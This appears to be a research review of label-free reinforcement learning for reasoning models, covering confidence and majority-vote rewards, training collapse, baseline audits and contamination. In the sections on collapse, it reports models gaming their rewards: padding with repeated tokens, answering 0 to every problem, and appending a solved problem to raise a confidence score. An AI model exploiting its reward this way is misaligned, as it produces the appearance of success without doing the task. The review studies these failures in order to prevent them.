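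Training collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with four or eight finished the whole pass without collapsing. A larger group identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer more consistently. Sampling at a higher temperature delayed the collapse but lowered the peak accuracy.

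A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that the reward and the penalty oppose each other and make training oscillate. The penalty may also just be too weak, because even a penalty against a frozen copy of the model offers almost no protection at $\beta = 0.1$, which is twenty times larger.

He and colleagues conclude that tuning affects when collapse happens but does not prevent it, and that even the most stable settings fail at roughly 1,000 steps. Their published tuning curves end at about step 260, so the later collapse is less well supported than the early ones. Self-certainty was a partial exception within those 260 steps. It was much less sensitive to the number of rollouts and the size of the updates, and it did not collapse, but it did not improve the model much either.

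### What collapsed models write

How training collapses depends on how each reward treats length and final answers. One reward is the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37 and one of 200 tokens has 0.13. In He and colleagues' runs, training on this reward led to very short answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on its logarithm, both length and accuracy dropped sharply.

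Averaged entropy has the opposite effect. Suppose a response has 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30 nats, and the model adds 500 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each. The average falls to 0.155 nats, so the reward improves although the solution is the same. With the summed entropy that Agarwal et al. used, the padding would raise the total from 150 to 155 nats and lower the reward. He et al. averaged both of their entropy rewards, which explains the padding in those runs.

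Zhao and colleagues tested an averaged negative-entropy reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which often repeated itself even before this training. After a few updates, the model responded to every prompt by repeating a single character. When a character has repeated many times, the next one is almost certain, so the entropy is close to zero and the reward is close to its maximum. Training the same model on self-certainty instead raised its MATH-500 score from 9.0 to 53.0 per cent. With the stronger Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy peaked at a similar level under both rewards, then declined steadily under the entropy reward but stayed near the peak under self-certainty.

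That comparison lasted only two passes through the MATH problems, so it can't rule out a later collapse under self-certainty. It also conflicts with *No Free Lunch*, in which self-certainty was one of the rewards that led to a decline on the same model and dataset. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but trained stably at $1 \times 10^{-6}$.

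Under majority voting, the easiest way to earn the full reward on every problem is to give the same answer to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues found that their collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Token entropy was therefore very high, while semantic entropy was close to zero. Monitoring only for low token entropy would miss this kind of collapse.

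The reasoning before the answer can still be correct after training collapses. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose in one example, and derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel in the other. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both and earned the full reward, because all the other rollouts also answered 0. The vote depends only on the final answer, so the reward does nothing to keep that answer consistent with the reasoning.

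### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 passes, using the averaged trajectory reward. They then checked the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. Training changed two greedy answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident without any change in correctness. The outcome depended mainly on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

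A greedy answer can change because the most likely tokens don't always lead to the most likely response. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. After A, it chooses evenly between two wrong continuations of the same length, and after B, it always gives the same correct continuation. Greedy decoding starts with A, but the most likely complete response starts with B. That response has probability 0.45, compared with 0.275 for each of the other two. The trajectory reward favours it, so training can make B the greedy choice.

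Training on a problem the model gets wrong can still help on other problems. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. Its greedy answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. Those answers had also improved when the model trained on the two problems directly, so its confidence was already known to favour the right answers there. The experiment does not show how often sharpening helps on other problems.

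The wrong answer doesn't help the model solve another problem, so the benefit must come from something more general. The model might learn to finish its solutions properly, or to prefer steps it can continue with confidence. These changes would help on problems where confident solutions tend to be right. Sharpening every token distribution by the same amount would not explain the result, because the greedy answers would stay the same.

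In a harsher test, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of the votes. After 100 steps of majority-vote training on these problems, none of the votes matched the correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose slightly, and the model did not collapse within 200 steps.

### The number and difficulty of the problems

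The small number of problems may explain why that run stayed stable. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The runs with 32 and 128 problems were stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Repetition alone doesn't cause the collapse, since the 32-problem run stayed stable while using each problem 600 times, and the 16,384-problem run collapsed even though it went through its data just over once.

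A problem stops affecting the model once all its rollouts agree, and a small training set soon reaches this point. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement, which it can easily reach by giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat et al. suggested this explanation after training on the 30 AIME 2024 questions, where the model's rollouts came to agree on nearly every question but accuracy stayed high. He et al. add that small sets change the model less overall. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

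Both explanations suggest that training directly on a small benchmark, as in TTRL and much of RENT, is relatively safe. When He and colleagues trained on 40 AMC problems for 600 steps, accuracy on AMC and AIME 2024 rose without collapsing. Stability on a small benchmark is therefore little evidence that the same reward would work on a large training set.

Whether training collapses depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as their number. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO-17k, about 5,800 problems, and trained for three passes without a collapse. Accuracy was comparable to training on the full set with correct labels. They chose the problems either by the original model's success rate, which requires labels, or by how often it gave its most common answer, which doesn't. On easy problems the rollouts already tend to agree on the right answer, so the model can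 earn more reward by solving them more reliably. The limit of a few hundred problems seen in He and colleagues' random subsets therefore doesn't apply to all training sets.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of DAPO-17k, about 170 labelled problems, to choose when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so this small sample was enough to find a near-optimal stopping point for the others.

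They also collected the original model's majority answers before training and used them as fixed labels. Training became stable and reached a similar accuracy to majority voting with votes updated during training. The fixed labels differ between problems, so a model that answers 0 to every problem gets almost no reward.

Computing the reward with a frozen model can make training less stable. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to compute self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its response, and response length jumped while accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model computed the score. Easy text can raise a confidence score on any problem, whereas a fixed label matches only one answer to one problem.

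Other methods make agreement harder to achieve. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to the original question with answers to a rephrased version. On three Qwen models trained on MATH, its voting accuracy stayed stable while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also rewards consistency in the intermediate reasoning. But a model that always answers 0 would give matching answers to both versions of a question, so rephrasing doesn't remove the degenerate solution. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described when label-free training works as an unsettled question.

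### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

Models differ greatly in how long they last under the same training. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent during majority-vote training. Nearly all the rollouts must share a wrong answer for this to happen, because a rollout with a different wrong answer earns 0 from both the vote and the correct label. They propose the measure as a cheap way to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct labels. The gains below are in percentage points on AIME 2024:

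| Starting model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from training with labels | Pass@256 minus pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Ranking the models by collapse step gives the same order as ranking them by gain from labels, apart from one tie. Ranking them by the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 gives a similar order, but the match is less close. The comparison covers only seven models, five of them from the Qwen family, so these results may not hold for other models.

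With the fastest settings, finding the collapse steps for all seven models took 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with labels. Detecting the collapse requires correct answers, because He and colleagues define reward accuracy by comparing the votes with them. They say that the measure needs no correct answers, but this is true only of the training.

It isn't clear which property of the starting model matters. Zhang and colleagues point to its entropy. They averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained the mixtures on self-certainty. Those with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while a mixture at 0.44 and the instruction-tuned model at 0.38 improved little or not at all. But adding more of the instruction-tuned model probably also improves formatting, so early training has less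 to correct.

He et al. found that high initial entropy did not protect against collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B started with higher entropy than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while the fine-tuned model's stayed above 80 per cent. The two findings are compatible if high entropy leaves room for quick early gains and the time to collapse depends on how often the model's confident answers are right.

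### Rewards from checking answers

A model can also produce its own reward by checking an answer instead of measuring confidence or agreement. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, one solution is $3 \times 5 + 7$. The model writes an expression, then judges in response to a second prompt whether the expression uses the right numbers and equals the target, and this judgement is the reward.

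Two Qwen3 base models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with trajectory entropy. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model found expressions that its own checks wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50 per cent, while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60 to more than 80 per cent with either of two checking prompts, but the base version succeeded with only one.

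An accurate check removes the main shortcut in majority voting, because one fixed expression can't equal every target. The model could still earn undeserved rewards by accepting wrong expressions, and the runs lasted only 500 to 600 steps. Countdown is also unusually easy to check. Checking the answer to a competition problem may require solving it again, and the model could repeat its original mistake.

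## Re-evaluations: baselines, answer formats and contaminated tests

A reported gain is the difference between a model's scores before and after training, so a starting score that is too low inflates it. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Three of the papers reward confidence: RENT, Intuitor, and Agarwal and colleagues' work on entropy minimisation. A fourth, by Shafayat and colleagues, uses majority voting. Most of the seven reported starting scores well below those in the official Qwen releases or in independent standardised tests. In several cases, the original model scored higher in those tests than the trained model did in the paper.

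### Starting scores that were too low

The main standard for comparison came from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, who tested many models with the same software, suitable prompts and sampling settings tuned for each model. They measured 64.3 per cent on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the same model and benchmark, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from 49.4. That paper is best known for its disputed results with random rewards, but it also tested three rewards that matter here:

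| Reward | Reported gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain over a start of 64.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Majority vote | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Correct labels | 28.8 | 13.9 |

The correction removes almost all the gain from the format reward, but less than 60 per cent of that from majority voting. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper, makes a similar rough estimate for the other rewards.

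*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the audit by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists a different fault for each of the label-free papers. The first version of RENT required an answer format for GSM8K that the original model often failed to follow. With the usual format, which puts the final answer in a box, the original model scored higher than the trained one. Intuitor's starting model was tested without worked examples in its prompt, and it matched or exceeded the trained model when they were added. Agarwal and colleagues sampled at too low a temperature, and Shafayat and colleagues reported lower starting scores than others had measured.

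Agarwal and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 24.9 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks before training and 42.9 per cent after EM-RL-token. Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores for the untrained model average 37.5 per cent on a comparable set of five. Correcting the baseline to that figure would reduce the gain from 18 points to about 5.

The audit compares published numbers without retesting the trained models, so it can't show how a better scoring program would change the gains. If the program added 15 points to both the starting and trained models' scores, the gain would stay the same, but it would shrink if the trained model already presented its answers properly and only the starting score rose. Only testing both models under the same conditions can distinguish these cases.

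Prabhudesai and colleagues responded by revising the RENT paper, and thanked Chandak, Goel and Prabhu for advice on evaluation. The revised starting score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 is 76.2 per cent, close to the standardised 77.1. In the text, the two Qwen2.5-Math models still start at or near zero, but the table now lists their starting scores on MATH-500 as 74.4 and 83.4. The Spurious Rewards team responded in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, where they released their models and reported that their results held across several prompts. They also found that, without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with a prompt of meaningless placeholder text than with Qwen's default prompt.

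### How lower entropy can repair a score

Suppose a model solves 64 per cent of problems but boxes its answer only three quarters of the time, whether or not the answer is right. If only boxed answers count, it scores 48 per cent. Training it to box every answer would add 16 points without helping it solve any more problems. A confidence reward can have this effect by discouraging rambling. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-3B in *No Free Lunch*, where the formatted score rose but the number of right answers did not.

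Sampling can produce the same illusion. Suppose a solution has 20 points at which the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it chooses the right token at all 20 points 12 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the right token's probability at each point to about 0.975 and the chance of a correct solution to 60 per cent. Entropy minimisation that raised the probabilities by the same amount would produce the same improvement at a temperature of 1. If the original and trained models always chose the most likely token, they would score the same.

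This doesn't explain every low starting score. If the temperature was already too low, as in the criticism of Agarwal and colleagues, making the model more confident would not fix that. The best temperature also varies between models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy for the reasoning models they tested, while Agarwal and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by lowering the temperature.

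Accuracy can also rise because a model stops declining to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that training often turns abstentions into confident answers. Ordinary accuracy counts lucky guesses as correct and scores wrong answers the same as abstentions.

### A reward for format alone

The revised RENT paper tests the format explanation directly by training the same models with a reward that depends only on whether the response has the required format. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

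| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 45.8 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| GPQA | 31.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

On AIME, the format reward accounts for 4.6 of the 16 points gained with RENT. AIME has only 30 problems, so these gains correspond to solving an average of 3.3 problems at baseline, 4.7 with the format reward and 8.1 with RENT. Across six models and five benchmarks, RENT beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons, which is good evidence that its effect goes beyond formatting.

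However, RENT trained on the test questions for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, it beat the format reward for only three of the six models. It led by 9.9 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but for the other five models, some of which had little room to improve, the difference ranged from −0.7 to +1.0 points and averaged about zero.

The control also doesn't rule out that some of RENT's lead over the format reward comes from sharper sampling. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.8 and didn't report the original model's results at lower temperatures.

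### Small benchmarks and random seeds

Even a properly measured score can vary a lot between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each, changing nothing else. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, where one is worth 2.5. They recommend averaging over at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

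Other details of the evaluation also affected scores. Changing the temperature shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, and moving one model to different hardware shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2 per cent on AIME with one evaluation program and 17.7 per cent with another, while a second model scored 26.6 per cent with both. Short limits on response length lowered scores by cutting off solutions, so a method that shortens responses could gain points under such a limit without improving the reasoning.

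RENT's AIME result is less affected by sampling noise because it uses 64 samples. But more samples don't reduce the variation between training runs, which was large in Gao and colleagues' one-problem experiments, or make a set of 30 problems representative of mathematics.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

Qwen models may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem's text and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word:

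| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given only the incomplete MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. Qwen is unlikely to have reached such high rates by guessing the end of each question from its beginning, because the rates on newer benchmarks were near zero.

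Memorised problems inflate a gain only if training makes the memorised answers easier to retrieve, because memorisation also raises the starting score. A confidence reward could do this, since a model is likely to be both confident and right about an answer it has memorised. The same reward would be much less accurate on new problems.

Formatting and memorisation can also combine. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's official chat template (the markers that normally surround a user's message) lowered the two base models' MATH-500 scores by about 20 to 28 points. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from flawed rewards was a return to its score without the template.

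Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps so that no model could have seen the problems before. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others. With a reward based on how close the answer was to the correct one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. The experiment shows that correct rewards work on new problems, but it doesn't show whether rewarding confidence also works, because they didn't train with an entropy reward.

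Gains from training with correct labels also appear smaller on a newer test. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that others had trained with labels. Its score rose from 20.7 to 28.0 per cent on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7 to 8.8 per cent on AIME 2025. This is consistent with some of the 2024 gain coming from memory, although a difference of a few problems could also be chance.

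### Gains where the model is already strong

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on leaked test problems. They argue that label-free training works when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. When nearly all its attempts are wrong, rewarding agreement or confidence mostly reinforces mistakes.

They compared rewards on mathematics and logic puzzles. Operation is a set of problems that define new mathematical operations, and SynLogic contains 35 types of synthetic puzzle. Scores are in per cent:

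| Model and task | Before | Format reward | Entropy minimisation | Majority vote | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 55.3 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 37.2 | 67.2 | 56.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 68.8 | 73.6 | 67.2 | 76.0 |
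| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 21.0 |

The SynLogic results support the argument most clearly. After training with correct labels, both models solved many more puzzles, while entropy minimisation had no effect. On BBH, a broader set of reasoning tasks, Qwen scored 45.2 per cent before training, 37.5 after entropy minimisation and 62.7 after training with correct labels.

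Llama's mathematics result fits less well. *Mirage or Method?* classes Llama as weak at mathematics, yet entropy minimisation improved its score almost as much as training with correct labels did. Both gains were small, at about 6 points, which left little room for a difference between them.

The Operation results are the best evidence that entropy minimisation can raise scores without leaked problems. Neither model could reproduce any of these problems from partial text, but entropy minimisation raised Llama's score by 13 points and Qwen's by 40, much more than Qwen gained from the format reward. However, a reward for wrong answers also raised Qwen's score, to 60.8 per cent, so a large part of its improvement didn't require a reward that identifies right answers.

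*Mirage or Method?* also has a baseline problem. It reports 40.8 per cent on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B before training, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6. Against the higher baseline, entropy minimisation would have gained 6.2 points and training on correct labels 6.4, while training on format alone would have lost 9. The paper also reports training the model on the MATH-500 questions themselves by majority voting, as in TTRL. That reached only 62.1 per cent, which is below the higher baseline.

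### Which label-free claims survive

The claim that training without labels can match training with labels holds up fairly well for Qwen on mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* reproduced the result, and a low starting score doesn't favour either method because both start from the same model and are scored on the same test. The match is less impressive than it first seemed, because much of the gain from both methods may have come from better formatting and sampling. Training without labels also falls short of training with labels on SynLogic, where the model has more to learn.

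Claims of large absolute gains need to be reduced, but some of the gains remain. Zuo and colleagues reported that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500. The gain is still 19 points from a baseline of 64.3, although they trained on the test questions and the model had probably already seen many of them. Training on the test questions may matter less than it appears, since Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training set gave nearly the same score as training on its test set.

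Agarwal and colleagues' result on Minerva is harder to dismiss. EM-RL-token reached 30.9 per cent, against a standardised starting score of 17.3. Minerva shows almost no sign of leakage, and the training problems came from elsewhere. Better formatting could still explain part of the difference.

Other claims still need an independent check. The audit didn't cover EMPO or one-problem entropy minimisation, although the experiment with a model pretrained from scratch already addresses leakage for one-problem minimisation. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested only models trained with labels or on worked solutions. Intuitor's gain on LiveCodeBench also needs rechecking, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* found signs that Qwen2.5 had memorised problems from that benchmark too.

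## Measurements under correct rewards: does entropy predict accuracy?

When a model trains on correct labels with no entropy term in the objective, its entropy usually falls while its accuracy rises. Within a single run, the two can be related closely enough that one predicts the other, but this relation largely disappears across training methods.

### One curve for entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families on mathematics and code. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the algorithms were GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME. Average token entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. Accuracy on separate test problems rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over the 11 models, most of both changes came early:

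| Gradient steps completed (of 2,400) | Share of total entropy loss | Share of total accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73% | 76% |
| 800 | 94% | Over 93% |

They then fitted a curve to each run, with $R$ as test accuracy, $H$ as average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ as constants:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It is 1 when the model is certain and 2 when it is split evenly between two tokens. At zero entropy, the formula gives an accuracy of $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the ceiling for training without intervention. If $a$ were 0.2 and $b$ were 0.7, for example, accuracy would be 37 per cent at an entropy of 0.5 and 48 per cent at 0.1, with a ceiling of 50 per cent.

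Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for code. The curve's constants hardly differed between GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, but they changed with model size and training data.

### What a fit across training steps can show

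Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for performance, which suggests that the loss of entropy produces the gain in accuracy. A fit across training steps can't establish this, because two quantities that change on the same schedule will fit each other whether or not one affects the other. Suppose that accuracy approaches a plateau $c$ and entropy approaches zero at the same rate:

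$$R_t = c - d\,e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad e^{H_t} = 1 + k\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Eliminating $t$ gives $R = -(d/k)\,e^{H} + c + d/k$. This is Cui and colleagues' formula, with a ceiling of $c$, even though entropy has no influence on accuracy in the example. Hao and colleagues found that entropy falls gradually under GRPO, so other measures that change smoothly during training might fit accuracy just as well.

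Entropy can predict accuracy without causing it as long as the run continues in the usual way, but the prediction may not hold when entropy is changed deliberately. If the curve still held, lowering entropy directly would raise accuracy up to the ceiling, and Chen and colleagues read the result as support for the view that lower entropy improves performance. Cui and colleagues instead want to preserve entropy so that training can pass the ceiling, which requires the curve to stop holding. They also report seeing no relation between entropy and performance once they intervened, and that work with other models or with data from another policy has found different entropy patterns.

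*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports a more direct test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on DAPO-17k while entropy was kept close to its starting value of 0.37. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4 to 45.4 per cent. Ordinary GRPO reached 45.0 per cent, but entropy fell to 0.02. The full gain in accuracy therefore did not require a large fall in entropy.

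### Similar accuracy at very different entropies

The same study trained many other versions of this model. In the table, accuracy is the average over 64 samples per problem:

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
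| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

The last two rows show that tokens with positive advantages drive the fall in entropy, which agrees with Hao and colleagues' comparison of correct and wrong rollouts. The two versions' final entropies differ by a factor of 60, but their accuracy differs by less than half a point. However, pass@64 is almost six points higher for the version with more entropy.

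*Revisiting Entropy* also reports rank correlations between entropy and accuracy. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correlation was +0.42 on AIME 2024 and between −0.15 and +0.09 on the other four mathematics benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench it was −0.89, so versions with lower entropy usually did better at code. This may be partly because the evaluation sampled at a temperature of 1, where a less certain model makes more slips. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, the correlation was +0.63 for Qwen but −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A rule for predicting accuracy from entropy would therefore have to change with both the task and the model.

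Yu and colleagues removed the effect of sampling by measuring accuracy with greedy decoding. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with six objectives. Four were GRPO, DAPO, and Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The other two, EP-GRPO and GTPO, are GRPO variants that use entropy to adjust the updates. These are the results for the 7B model, without Clip-Cov, whose run failed before the end:

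| Objective | Average of five benchmarks (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MATH-500 pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.5 | 36.0 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 31.7 | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 33.4 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| KL-Cov | 35.7 | 68.6 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 31.0 | 73.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 31.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

The objectives ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, but the model reached 71.0 per cent on MATH-500, less than a point below GRPO. With the 3B model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and had lower average accuracy. GTPO fell behind under repeated sampling, where its pass@64 was the lowest at both model sizes and more than five points below the base model's.

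The study used one training seed and one model family, and some of the benchmarks are small, so minor differences in the five-benchmark average mean little. GTPO's result on MATH-500 is more reliable, and it shows that a model can reach ordinary greedy accuracy with almost no token entropy.

### What the average mixes together

Yu and colleagues explain the weak relation by splitting entropy according to whether the response is correct. Let $p$ be the probability that a response to a given problem is correct, and let $C$ record whether it is. Trajectory entropy is then

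$$H_{\text{traj}} = H(C) + p\,H(y \mid \text{correct}) + (1-p)\,H(y \mid \text{wrong})$$

The first term is uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, and the other two are the variety among its correct and wrong responses. Suppose a model has eight equally likely responses to a problem, four of them correct by different methods and four wrong. Its trajectory entropy is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. If training removes the four wrong responses and leaves the others equally likely, entropy falls to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent. If training instead removes two correct and two wrong responses, entropy falls by the same amount, but accuracy stays at 50 per cent and the model loses two of its four correct methods.

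The average token entropy that training software usually records is also a mixture:

$$H_{\text{tok}} = p\,H_{\text{tok}}^{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{tok}}^{\text{wrong}}$$

Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong responses than in correct ones in all 12 comparisons they show. Hard problems could explain this, since they could produce both more errors and more uncertainty. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 40 to 57 questions for which each model had given at least eight correct and eight wrong responses. Wrong responses still had higher entropy in all 12 cases, and the confidence interval excluded equality in 10. The two exceptions were the GTPO models, which had almost no entropy left.

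Because of this difference, higher accuracy can itself lower the average entropy. If token entropy is 0.1 in correct responses and 0.5 in wrong ones, raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.18, even though neither kind of response has become more certain. Part of the relation in Cui and colleagues' curve may therefore arise because rising accuracy lowers entropy. This can't explain the whole curve, because an average close to zero requires entropy to fall within both kinds of response.

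Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by method to separate variety in method from variety in wording. They used a judge model for the grouping and checked it against human labels. They then took the exponential of the entropy over methods as the effective number of methods. Every trained model had a lower effective number than its base model, retaining between 83.7 and 99.9 per cent of it. Models that retained more also tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 at 3B and 1.00 at 7B. These correlations cover only six objectives at 3B and five at 7B, but they suggest that variety in method matters more for repeated sampling than total entropy does.

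### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Lower entropy also goes with overconfidence. *Revisiting Entropy* compared the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probabilities to correct responses. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. The effect was stronger when the objective also pushed entropy down and weaker when it included an entropy bonus. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same narrowing after GRPO.

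The paper takes the narrower gap as a sign of worse calibration, but a gap between log-probabilities has to shrink as both values approach zero. If the average goes from −0.20 to −0.02 for correct responses and from −0.30 to −0.03 for wrong ones, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, although correct responses still have the higher average. The rise in confidence on wrong responses is more worrying than the narrower gap.

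Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its mean confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also computed the average amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy, counting only the confidence levels where the model was overconfident. This error grew from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. They define confidence as the probability of the whole response, but 0.88 would be remarkably high for a long solution, so they may have adjusted it for length.

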